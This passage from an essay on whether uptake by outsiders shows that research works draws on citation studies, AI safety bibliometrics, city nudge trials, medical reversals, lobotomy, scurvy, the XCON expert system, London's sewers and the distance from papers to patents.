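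Another of their results can be interpreted only by comparison with other fields. Language processing received far fewer citations than it made, but this was true of all 23 fields. The imbalance is therefore a feature of the data, and is not evidence that language processing takes more from other fields than it gives back.

To allow for such effects, Wahle and colleagues also calculated relative measures, which subtract the average for all fields from the share of citations that one field gives another. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) applies the idea to AI papers grouped by funding source. Industry-funded papers cited work without industry funding less than other papers did, though the paper describes this insularity as moderate. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% reached high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with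 none.

AI methods have meanwhile spread widely in other sciences. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that almost 75% of papers using AI, across many disciplines, cite at least one computer science paper. That is nearly as high as the share of all research papers that cite any other field. The measure is generous, since it counts a biologist who cites one paper only to credit a piece of software. The result is also compatible with the inward turn in language processing, because biologists can rely on AI methods every day while the people who develop them read less and less outside computing.

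### Measurements of AI safety research

Research on AI safety is harder to measure because so much of it appears outside journals. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed work and acknowledges that this leaves out a significant part of the field, including preprints and research self-published by AI companies. Mosbach and colleagues likewise left out articles on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and posts by the company Anthropic. Anyone who defines the field as its peer-reviewed papers will treat a company's alignment team as outsiders and mistake the team's use of its own method for uptake by another group.

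Papers on AI ethics, the field closest to AI safety, rarely engage with safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines how papers in the two fields refer to each other. It finds that 75% of the ethics papers never mention safety research and another 21% mention it without engaging with it. Among the ethics papers that refer to safety work, 5.5% reject its whole framing, for example by arguing that a focus on future catastrophes obscures harm AI is already doing. Only 0.9% of the safety papers that refer to ethics work reject its whole framing. A count of citations from other fields would treat these rejections as uptake.

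Total counts of uptake can mislead because they depend on how many papers are in each group. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compares papers that introduce safety tests for large language models with other papers on the safety of such models. By total count, among subjects only indirectly related to the research, law had the most links to the other papers, with 110, and medicine had the most links to the papers with tests, with nine. But in at least one area, the papers with tests reached more scientific fields on average than the papers without them. That area is research on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads.

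*Whose fairness?* (2026) ranks the topics in a collection of 692 papers on bias in AI twice, first by citations from within the collection and then by citations from anywhere. The order is almost the same in both rankings. Some agreement is inevitable because the second count includes the first, but outsiders may also share the field's priorities. Subtracting the internal citations from the second count would be a fairer test of whether they do.

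### A share that rises while use stays the same

The errors caused by growth and by boundaries are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose landslide papers receive 1,000 citations from landslide researchers and 250 from geographers in one year. The outside share is 250 out of 1,250, or 20%. Over the next ten years, geography triples in size while landslide research stays the same size.

| | First year | Ten years later |
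|---|---|---|
| Citations from landslide researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Citations from geographers | 250 | 750 |
| Outside share of citations to landslide papers | 20% | 43% |
| All references made by geographers | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| Share of geographers' references that go to landslide papers | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The outside share has more than doubled, to 43%, but landslide research makes up no more of geographers' references than before. The last row gives the corrected figure, which divides outside citations by the number of references the citing field makes, as Angrist and colleagues did for economics.

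The correction works only if landslide research stayed the same size. If its output had doubled, a constant 0.1% would mean that each landslide paper received, on average, half as much of geographers' attention. So one should also divide by the number of papers the field published.

If nothing grew after the first year but the database moved a journal on snow avalanches out of landslide research and into a separate field, the first year's 1,250 citations would have to be sorted again.

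1. Of the 1,000 internal citations, 150 went to papers in the avalanche journal. They drop out of the count, because those papers no longer belong to landslide research.
2. Another 200 were citations that the avalanche journal made to other landslide papers. They now count as outside citations.
3. The remaining 650 are still internal.
4. Of the 250 citations from geographers, 50 went to the avalanche journal and drop out, which leaves 200.

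There are now 400 outside citations and 650 internal ones, so the outside share has risen from 20% to 38% even though the references are the same. Using one list of journals for every year avoids this problem. If experts disagree about whether avalanche research belongs to the field, the judge can calculate the share both ways to see whether the conclusion depends on the definition.

Boundaries between topics are often uncertain in practice. Septiandri and colleagues had a program assign each paper to a topic by comparing its abstract with a list of keywords. The sustainability topic included a well-known paper on the hidden costs of maintaining machine-learning software. Only nine of the sustainability papers had reached patents, so moving one heavily cited paper to another topic could noticeably change the result.

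### When uptake is rewarded

In the United Kingdom, part of a university's public research funding depends on the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment held every few years. Since 2014 the assessment has included uptake. Each department submits case studies, short accounts with evidence of how its research changed something outside universities. Panels that include academics and users of research score them for reach and significance. These scores made up 20% of the overall result in 2014 and 25% in 2021.

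A case study can describe effects that a citation count leaves out, such as how a railway changed its speed limits because of a landslide model and what happened to the number of accidents. But universities choose their best examples, so nobody can work out from them what fraction of a field's results found a use. Case studies are also expensive. RAND Europe, a research institute that evaluated the 2014 exercise, estimated that universities spent about £55 million on their impact submissions, which contained nearly 7,000 case studies.

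Other measures agree only partly with the panels. Bornmann, Haunschild and Adams (2019) found that papers behind the case studies were mentioned more often in news and policy documents than papers that universities had submitted as examples of their best research. But among the case studies themselves, mentions were almost unrelated to the panels' scores, and some correlations were negative. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the assessment publishes scores for whole departments rather than individual case studies. The panels may also have been judging how much had changed, which a count of mentions does not capture.

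Researchers and universities have adapted to the rewards. In 2014 a department that entered fewer than 15 full-time staff needed two case studies, and one that entered 15 needed three. A department with only two good case studies therefore had a reason to keep its entry below 15. Universities also hired staff to find users of their research and collect letters from them. Grant applicants had a similar incentive, because British funders used to ask them to describe the impact they expected. Some of the academics whom Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed in the United Kingdom and Australia admitted to exaggerating in such statements.

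Rewards of this kind weaken uptake as evidence even if every story is true. In the earlier example, the railways' routine use of landslide software had a likelihood ratio of 3 (60% against 20%). If universities now pay people to persuade railways to try the software, and this raises the chances to 80% and 50%, the ratio falls to 1.6. Finding that the railways routinely use the software then raises the funder's estimate from 20% to only 29%, instead of 43%.

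## How to tell whether adopters chose what works

The case for using outsiders as judges of research assumes that adopters, who bear the consequences of bad choices, are more likely to take up results that work than results that don't. Testing this assumption requires a record of every result the adopters were offered, including those they turned down, and a separate measurement of how well each one worked. Most studies of uptake have neither, because they start from results that have already been adopted.

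### Official letters in 30 US cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) had both. It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a "nudge", a small change in wording or presentation meant to get people to do something, such as pay an overdue sewer bill or turn up for a police entrance exam. The city sent the nudge to randomly chosen residents and compared them with others who got an ordinary message or none. On average, the nudges raised the response rate by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

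Two to six years after the trials, the researchers asked every department what it had sent since. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions again. Cities had adopted 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27%.

Conditions for adoption were unusually good. The departments had helped design the messages, legal and political objections had come up before the trial, and the nudge team had presented the results in plain language. In 15 cases a city employee still claimed to remember the result, and in 14 of those the employee was right.

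The table expresses the findings as likelihood ratios for three claims about a nudge. The last column shows the probability that someone who starts at 50% would assign to each claim after learning that the city adopted the nudge.

| Claim about the nudge | Adopted if true | Adopted if false | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had a statistically significant positive effect | 10 of 33 (30%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 1.2 | 55% |
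| Its effect was in the top third, rather than the bottom third | 9 of 24 (38%) | 4 of 24 (17%) | about 2.2 | 69% |
| It changed a message the city already sent | 14 of 21 (67%) | 6 of 52 (12%) | 5.8 | 85% |

In the first row, half of the 20 adopted nudges had passed their trials, compared with 45% of all the nudges tested, so adoption was almost no evidence that a nudge had passed.

The second row is more encouraging, but the sample is too small to show which row is nearer the truth. If two cities in the top third had declined and two in the bottom third had adopted, the counts would have been 7 and 6 out of 24 and the ratio only 1.2. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 for the first ratio and from about 0.8 to 6.3 for the second. These intervals don't account for cities that ran several trials. Both include 1, which would mean that adoption is no evidence at all, and each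 includes the other row's estimate. Reliably detecting a gap as small as 30% against 25% would take more than a thousand trials in each group.

The two rows also measure different things. A very large trial can find a significant effect that is too small to interest a city treasurer, and a small trial can miss significance even when its effect would bring in a lot of money. The second row also leaves out the middle third, where cities adopted 7 of 25.

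Experts expected cities to be much more selective than they were. DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of nudge units and governments, to predict the results. On average, they expected cities to adopt 47% of the nudges with a significant positive effect and 11% of those with no effect or a negative one. Cities actually adopted 25% of the second group. A judge without data will probably overestimate how selective adopters are.

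### Why routine mattered more than evidence

By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. The experts expected this to make a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues explain the gap by splitting adoption into two decisions. A city first has to decide whether to send anything, and then what to say. A city that already posts a yearly reminder about business taxes has made the first decision and only has to change the text. If the reminder existed only for the trial, someone has to find staff, a budget and a place in the calendar before the wording matters. After the trials of new messages, cities sent nothing further in 46 of 52 cases and sent the nudge in the other six.

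Postage doesn't explain the difference, since cities adopted 5 of 6 nudges in existing online messages and 4 of 24 in new ones. The difference also doesn't seem to come from well-run cities both sending more letters and adopting more nudges, because the gap was just as wide between trials in the same city. Officials' enthusiasm could still matter, but they had probably been keener on the new messages, which took more work to set up.

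Evidence seems to have influenced adoption more when cities already had a routine for sending the message. For these existing messages, cities adopted 9 of the 10 nudges with a significant positive effect and 5 of the 11 others, about twice the rate. When a trial had tested several nudges and the city adopted one, it chose the most effective in five of six cases.

Adoption that takes effort should not be assumed to be a stronger sign of quality. It was one when Amazon's engineers took up a method that most of their profession thought impractical. But in the city data, only one of the six new messages that cities kept had a significant positive effect. Six cases are too few to show that effort is a bad sign.

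The researchers surveyed staff from cities that had let effective nudges lapse, along with 45 officials elsewhere, about what would help them to keep sending a successful message. Out of seven options, they rated having senior decision-makers make it a priority highest and stronger evidence lowest. Across the 73 trials, adopting every nudge with a positive effect would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points from the nudges the cities actually adopted.

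These were small, cheap changes in one country, so the exact ratios can't be assumed to hold for surgery or software. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 41 projects funded by the US aid agency that shows the same pattern. Projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one, although lower costs may explain some of the difference. So if railways have adopted landslide software, it is worth finding out whether the software came as an update to a signalling system they already used.

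A looser kind of uptake followed the evidence more closely. In 22% of cases, the city had reused the idea in another message or later run its own trials. This was about 26 percentage points more likely after a significant positive result, with other features of the trial held constant. The finding is exploratory and depends on what staff chose to mention, but it suggests that reusing an idea in a new setting may be better evidence that adopters chose what works than continuing to use it in the original one.

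### Medical reversals

City officials had a trial of every message, but doctors have often had to decide without one. In an interview with Ipaktchian (2012), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis said that the medical profession had adopted many ineffective practices long ago on little or no evidence. When someone later runs a good trial, it may lead to a medical reversal, which is a finding that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less.

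Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, looked for such findings in every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one that was already in use. Of those, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to two other leading journals and to later years. They found 396 reversals in 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%, but the total included trials of new treatments, which cannot produce a reversal. Among the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, the rate was 24%, which is the figure to compare with the earlier 40%. The rate also depends on definitions. The team dropped 19 apparent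 reversals that later reviews of the evidence contradicted, and it counted a practice as established even if only some doctors used it. In leading cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals* identified 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

None of these percentages measures how often medical practice is wrong. A news summary, Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013), opened with the claim that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. That would follow only if researchers tested a random sample of practices, but they have good reason not to run trials of practices that clearly work, such as setting a broken leg.

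Suppose medicine has 1,000 practices. Doctors doubt 200 of them, and half of those are useless. They trust the other 800, and 5% of those are useless. The true error rate is therefore 14%. If researchers test 80 of the doubted practices and 20 of the trusted ones, they can expect to reverse 40 of the first group and one of the second, or 41% of the practices tested.

Trials in leading journals may exaggerate how often common treatments fail. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon, suggests on the website Science-Based Medicine that researchers are most likely to send these journals the trials that overturn a common treatment. Other failures can go undetected, because specialists and manufacturers who earn money from a doubtful practice have little reason to test it. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, note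 that unproven practices are more common than contradicted ones. They cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments. In that analysis, the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of the treatments.

Even a perfectly measured error rate would not give a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out the treatments that doctors turned down. Suppose doctors are offered 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work, and they adopt 60 of those 100 and 40 of the other 900. Although 40% of what they adopt is useless, a treatment that works is 13.5 times as likely to be adopted as one that doesn't, so adoption is strong evidence that a treatment works. If instead 600 of the 1,000 work and doctors adopt half of everything, 40% of what they adopt is again useless, but the ratio is 1 and adoption is no evidence. The reversal studies cannot distinguish these two cases, but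 the city study could, because it included every trial the cities had completed with the nudge team, whether or not they used the result.

### Lobotomy

Some of what doctors adopted did great harm. In 1935 the physiologists Fulton and Jacobsen cut the connections of the frontal lobes in two apes and reported that their disturbed behaviour improved. According to *The Legacy of Egas Moniz*, the Portuguese neurologist Moniz built on this work. He believed that fixed patterns of thought take over the mind in illnesses such as schizophrenia. He thought he could break up these patterns by cutting the nerve fibres between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain.

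Moniz and the surgeon Almeida Lima operated on 20 patients. According to *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025), Moniz reported that 35% lost their symptoms completely, 35% improved a little and 30% did not improve. He had no comparison group, so he could not know how many would have improved anyway. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* also raises the possibility of biased reporting. In a 1937 paper, Moniz called the operation "always safe" and mentioned no adverse events.

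The neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts brought lobotomy to the United States in 1936. Six days after surgery, their first patient, Alice Hammatt, was agitated and disoriented and had trouble with language, but they still considered the operation a success. Freeman later took up a faster version through the eye socket. Moniz won a Nobel Prize for the operation in 1949. Around 50,000 people in the United States had lobotomies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. In England and Wales, more than 10,000 patients had lobotomies between 1942 and 1954, and a study published in 1961 claimed that over 40% of them recovered or greatly improved. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of hospitals in the English county of Devon, questions that figure because the study came too early to assess long-term effects.

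Pressures on hospitals help explain this. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* links the indiscriminate use of lobotomy partly to the shortage of other treatments and partly to the hope of relieving overcrowded asylums. Hospitals in Devon first tried the operation in 1943, and it was supposed to benefit staff as well as patients. A quiet, manageable patient was a good outcome for a crowded ward even if the patient had lost much of their personality, just as an AI system's users may approve of a wrong answer.

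March and Geloso (2018), in *Gordon Tullock Meets Phineas Gage*, put more of the blame on government funding. They argue that public funding of state hospitals expanded and prolonged the use of lobotomy in the United States despite wide scientific agreement that it did not work. As evidence, they point out that the operation had virtually disappeared from private hospitals while public ones continued to perform it. Public hospitals probably also held more of the patients nobody knew how to treat, which could explain the difference even if the funding was not at fault. On either account, a hospital that needed quieter wards had a reason to adopt lobotomy whether or not it treated the illness, so the operation's spread was very weak evidence that it was an effective treatment.

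Deaths, haemorrhages and damage to patients' personalities eventually discredited lobotomy. But hospitals gave it up at about the time they got another way to calm patients. Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic drug, reached American hospitals in 1954. *Dromokaition Psychiatric Hospital of Athens* describes a hospital that took up lobotomy in 1948 and gradually abandoned it during the 1950s, partly because such drugs had arrived. It is hard to say when the results alone would have led hospitals to stop.

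### Handwashing and citrus

Practitioners have also ignored correct results. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. The hospital assigned women to a clinic by the day they arrived, so the two groups of mothers were similar. In 1846, 11.4% of mothers died in the doctors' clinic and 2.8% in the midwives', mostly from childbed fever.

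Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the doctors' clinic, found the likely cause in March 1847, when a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying matter from corpses to the mothers. In May he made the doctors and students wash their hands in chlorinated lime solution. In 1848 the death rate was 1.3% in both clinics.

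The hospital did not renew Semmelweis's post when it ended in 1849, and most leading obstetricians in Europe rejected his explanation. It did not fit theories that blamed bad air or the patient's constitution, and it implied that doctors had been killing their patients. Semmelweis made things worse by not publishing a full account until 1861. Disinfection became normal in the few decades after his death in 1865, once Joseph Lister had introduced antiseptic surgery and germ theory had explained why disinfection worked.

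The use of citrus fruit to treat scurvy, a disease caused by lack of vitamin C, took about as long to win acceptance. On George Anson's naval expedition of 1740 to 1744, about 1,400 of some 1,900 men died, more of them from scurvy than from any other cause. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took 12 sailors with scurvy and gave each of six pairs a different remedy, including cider, vinegar and sea water. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty within a week. Lind published the result in 1753, but the Royal Navy did not begin to issue lemon juice throughout the fleet until 1795. The navy's hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and two in 1806.

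The delay had causes other than stubbornness. Lind thought that scurvy had several causes, and he recommended a concentrated juice that would keep on long voyages. Heating the juice to concentrate it destroyed much of the vitamin C, so anyone who tried it on a ship could honestly report that citrus had failed. This is the problem of fidelity again, since the adopters were testing something weaker than the fruit that had worked.

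The Navy later made a similar mistake without noticing. In the 1860s it switched from lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened voyages by then, so most sailors got fresh food before they could fall ill. Scurvy returned on an Arctic expedition in 1875, after the Navy had spent years issuing juice that gave little protection.

Anyone who judged naval medicine by uptake in 1780 would have missed Lind's cure for scurvy, which was then 33 years old. Lack of uptake may be weak evidence in ordinary cases too. In the US cities, officials let 70% of the nudges with a significant positive effect lapse, and 75% of the others. Learning that a nudge lapsed therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.93, which lowers a 50% probability that it had such an effect only to 48%. But we can't tell from the stories of Semmelweis and Lind how often neglect is a mistake,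 because they are famous for being right, and far fewer people remember the useless remedies that practitioners were right to ignore.

### What to check about the adopters

Vienna's doctors had monthly death rates and a second clinic to compare them with, and most of their profession still drew the wrong conclusion, so seeing outcomes does not guarantee a good choice. But adopters who cannot see outcomes have to rely on luck, reputation or somebody else's trial. It also matters which outcomes they see. Doctors could see that wards were quieter after lobotomies, but that did not tell them whether the patients were better off.

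A given period of use is stronger evidence that a tool works when failures would show up quickly. Suppose a railway has a one in five chance of a landslide each winter, and its warning software is useless. The chance that no landslide exposes the software is 64% over two winters (0.8 × 0.8) and 11% over ten. Two years of satisfied customers are therefore very weak evidence that this software works, but they would be ample for a program that sorts parcels, because sorting errors turn up within days.

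Adopters also need a fair comparison. Surgeons once treated angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, by tying off arteries in the chest. The operation became popular because patients in small, uncontrolled studies seemed to get better. Then two trials, published in 1959 and 1960, compared it with a sham operation and found no difference. The improvement surgeons had seen was real, but they were wrong to credit it to tying off the arteries. The same problem affects vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a fractured bone of the spine. Prasad, Cifu and Ioannidis (2012) warn that trials without a sham control might keep showing a benefit, because undergoing the procedure may be enough to relieve pain.

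A final test is whether adopters drop what fails. Gorski's main reply to critics of medicine is that doctors do. He writes on Science-Based Medicine that surgeons stopped tying off the arteries soon after the two trials, and that cancer doctors stopped giving bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer almost as soon as a trial had shown no gain in survival. By contrast, he cannot name one alternative medicine treatment that practitioners gave up because of a trial. On this view, a long list of reversals is a sign that a field is working well. Advisory Board reports that Ioannidis also called the 146 reversals success stories.

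The reply is a good one, but practitioners correct some mistakes more readily than others. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a review of research on how doctors give up treatments, lists several studies in which the use of hormone therapy after menopause fell after a large trial found it harmful. One of them describes the fall as rapid. In 2007, a trial found that for patients with stable angina, routine use of heart stents, small tubes that hold narrowed arteries open, was no better than starting with drugs. Prasad and Ioannidis report that stenting in the United States fell by 13% in the following month but was back at its earlier level by 2010. Defenders of stenting criticised the trial and produced new studies that measured less important outcomes. The trial had found only a lack of benefit, which is easier to dispute than harm and much harder for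 a doctor to notice in a patient.

Correction also depends on somebody running a trial of the treatment. Until then, a treatment that will fail the trial looks as well established as one that will pass. Only 27% of the articles on medical practices that Prasad and colleagues reviewed tested a practice already in use.

Some adopters ask for a trial before they commit. In 2005 US regulators allowed limited use of a stent for narrowed arteries in the brain, based on one uncontrolled study. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, said the next year that it would pay for the procedure only within a randomised trial, and it kept to this despite pressure from the manufacturer. In the trial's results, reported in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those who received only drugs and other medical care. By then only a few hundred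 Americans had received the device, according to Prasad and Ioannidis, while millions had received heart stents for stable angina.

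## How to tell a useful by-product from progress on the central problem

Adopters can choose carefully, measure the outcomes and keep only what works, yet what they keep may have little to do with the problem the field set out to solve. Fields also sometimes make progress on their central problem decades before anyone outside needs the solution. Someone who judges fields by uptake will therefore overrate those with popular by-products and underrate those whose discoveries have no users yet.

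### How XCON worked

In the 1980s many large companies adopted expert systems, which are programs that copy a specialist's decisions by applying hundreds or thousands of rules. The best-known was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a US computer manufacturer, used to check its orders. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Employees had to look through each order for missing or incompatible parts and plan how to assemble the machine. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this with conventional programs.

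John McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, describes how he built the program, which he called R1, at Carnegie Mellon University. It worked in a repeating cycle:

1. The program loads the order into its working memory, along with facts about each component, such as the number of slots it needs.
2. It compares the contents of the memory with all its rules. In plain English, one rule runs roughly as follows: if you are placing circuit modules, the next module connects terminals, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then check whether there is panel space for it.
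3. If several rules fit, the program usually applies the one that matches the most details, so a rule for a special case overrides a general one.
4. Applying the rule changes the working memory, for example by recording that a module now has a place. Different rules then fit, and the cycle starts again.
5. When no rule for the current subtask fits, the program moves on to the next subtask. At the end it prints diagrams for the technicians.

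A typical order took about 1,000 steps. The rules contained enough knowledge to pick the right move at almost every step, so the program rarely had to search through alternatives or undo its work.

In late 1979, six DEC experts checked the program's output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. Ten were in details finer than the human staff normally worked out. DEC began regular use in January 1980. Managers expected at least 90% of orders to come out right, but between May and December staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some reports were false alarms or came from typing errors in the order. The program's rules or data were at fault in about three-fifths of the reports, or 24% of all orders, close to the mistake rate in the original test. DEC kept the program and corrected it as the reports came in.

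This was strong uptake, because DEC could see the mistakes and still thought the program worth having. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, DEC claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system. DEC had a reason to quote a high figure, because it sold computers to people who built such programs. But even a much lower figure would have covered the costs. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining all its internal expert systems, and if each cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been under $9 million.

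### Why the boom ended

Time reports that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could look to when judging what the technology was worth. In *R1 And Beyond*, DEC engineer Stephen Polit describes how its success made AI a more legitimate subject for industry. IBM soon had 50 expert systems in use. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) cites estimates that companies were investing about $1 billion a year by 1985.

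Because so many companies were responding to the same success, much of this uptake was not independent evidence. McDermott had also been lucky with XCON's task. He had nearly started with an older range of DEC computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If he had done so, he thought, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON.

The main problem for adopters was maintenance. XCON had about 250 rules as a prototype in April 1979, 850 at the end of 1980 and 2,500 a few years later. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that by 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. At that rate, DEC's staff had to write or revise about 12 rules every working day. The program still performed well enough, but changing it was getting harder. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping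 the rules current and consistent XCON's most serious drawback.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed on cases their rules did not cover. Early versions of XCON laid out the cabinets in a straight line, as if every customer's room were endlessly long, so the program could not always work out the cable lengths. It also added the missing parts to every incomplete order, but the factory staff wanted to build what they could while somebody asked the customer about the rest. A new employee would probably have learned this in a week, but McDermott and his colleagues had to write about 50 more rules for the incomplete orders and 100 for the floor plans.

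DEC could afford this work, but few other companies could. Many bought expert system software to replace specialists, then found they had to hire specialists to maintain it. The market collapsed around the end of the decade. Communications of the ACM contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also came from research laboratories and reached the market at about the same time. Relational databases became standard for storing company records, and the businesses that sold them thrived.

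The end of the boom does not prove that the method was useless. Senator points out that database products such as Oracle's adopted rule-based processing as one feature among many, so companies kept using the technique after they stopped calling it AI.

### What XCON had shown about intelligence

Judging whether XCON was progress on AI's central problem requires a statement of that problem from before the boom. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, described an attempt to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. XCON solved a problem that had previously needed people, but it had no concepts beyond those its builders wrote down and could not improve itself.

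The best argument for counting XCON as progress is that it fits a view many AI researchers came to hold in the 1970s, that intelligence depends more on having a great deal of knowledge than on powerful methods of reasoning. XCON did expert work with very little search, and McDermott found that it needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. DEC's earlier failures with conventional programs also suggest that AI research had contributed something.

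People had to supply all of XCON's knowledge by hand, and it was useful only for configuring DEC computers. The adopters were also not using the more ambitious research. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) write in *Expert Systems* that programs that reason from first principles were too slow for large practical problems, so only researchers used them. Practical systems mostly relied on ready-made tactics. XCON's success was therefore strong evidence that a program can do some expert jobs by following enough rules, but very weak evidence that researchers were close to a machine that could learn, or cope with a situation nobody had described to it.

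### Sewers and the theory of bad air

The theory behind XCON was incomplete, but a practice can also succeed when the theory behind it is false. In the 1840s most British doctors and officials believed that epidemics came from miasma, the foul air given off by rotting matter. Edwin Chadwick, a civil servant, relied on this theory in his 1842 report on the living conditions of the labouring population, which called for better drains, a constant supply of water and the removal of filth from streets and houses. Parliament passed a Public Health Act in 1848. In the hot summer of 1858, when the smell of the Thames disrupted its sittings, Parliament gave London's public works board the power to build a large new sewer system.

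The engineer Joseph Bazalgette designed London's new sewers, which carried the city's sewage to outfalls well downstream. Cholera spreads mainly through water that contains human waste, so the sewers helped to stop it, even though many of their supporters were trying to get rid of a smell. The city's last major epidemic, in 1866, struck mainly in a part of the East End where the new sewers were not yet working.

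Miasma theory was false, but judged by uptake it would have looked like a triumph. Officials followed its advice and built sewers at enormous expense, and death rates fell. Sewers carry away both the smell and the contaminated water, so their success had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it was about as likely if bad air caused disease as if contaminated water did.

The theories could be told apart only where they called for different actions. In the late 1840s, London officials tried to reduce the smell by flushing cesspools and drains into the Thames, where many people got their drinking water. This made sense if disease came from bad air, but it probably made the 1848–49 cholera epidemic worse.

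John Snow, a doctor who believed that cholera spread through water, found a cleaner comparison in the epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets in south London, often to neighbouring houses. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream, beyond most of the city's sewage, while Southwark and Vauxhall still drew from the dirty part of the river. In the first seven weeks, Snow counted 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among Lambeth's customers and 315 among Southwark and Vauxhall's. Neighbours breathed the same air, so miasma could not easily explain a difference of that size. An official committee still rejected his explanation the following year.

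A judge can use the same approach in other fields. If two theories support what the adopters did, the adopters' success doesn't help in choosing between them, and it is better to look for a decision that only one theory supports.

### How far research is from a patent

Results on a field's central problem can also go unused for a long time, or reach users by an unnoticed route. In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) measured how closely research connects to patented inventions, using about 32 million papers and 4.8 million US patents. A count of patent citations includes only the papers that patents cite directly, but their method also follows the chain of citations behind those papers.

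Suppose a physicist publishes paper A, on how water moves through packed grains. Paper B cites it in a model of water pressure inside slopes, and paper C cites B in a design for a sensor. A company then patents a landslide alarm, and the patent cites C. The distance of each paper from the patent is the number of citations in the chain:

| Paper | Shortest route to a patent | Distance |
|---|---|---|
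| C, the sensor | C → patent | 1 |
| B, the slope model | B → C → patent | 2 |
| A, the physics | A → B → C → patent | 3 |

If another patent later cites B directly, B's distance falls to 1 and A's to 2, because the method always takes the shortest route.

By this measure, 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent, and 61% of patents connect back to a paper. They are typically two to four steps apart, and mathematics is among the most distant subjects. The delay between paper and patent grows with the distance, from under a decade for papers that patents cite directly to roughly two decades or more for papers several steps away. Jones said in Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that he had not expected the 80% figure to be so high.

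The figure shows that a lack of direct users is poor evidence that research has led to nothing. It is much weaker evidence that the research mattered to the invention, because any link in the chain may be a passing mention. Suppose only one citation in five is to work that the citing document relied on. If the three links from the physics paper to the patent are independent, the chance that all three reflect such reliance is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.8%. Having many routes from a paper to a patent raises the chance that at least one reflects reliance at every link, but a paper that everybody cites out of habit also has many routes. Greenberg's study of the amyloid claim shows how much a statement can change as it passes along a chain of citations.

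A patent is not proof of a valuable invention. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer find that patents closer to science are more novel and more likely to have very high or very low value.

### Basic and applied medical research

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, used a stricter test that counts only direct citations. They followed 365,380 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, usually owned by a university or hospital, but 31% produced research that a private company's patent later cited. Under 1% led directly to a patent on a drug that had reached the market, and 5% produced research that such a patent cited. A funder who counted only her own researchers' patents would have missed most of the uptake.

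Company patents cited basic research almost as often as applied research. They cited the results of 35% of grants for work on a disease and 30% of other grants, and the rates for research with and without patients were nearly identical. Work that was not about a disease took longer to lead to marketed drugs, but it was still leading to new ones after the numbers for disease research had begun to level off. Anyone who evaluated it a few years after the funding ended would have undervalued it.

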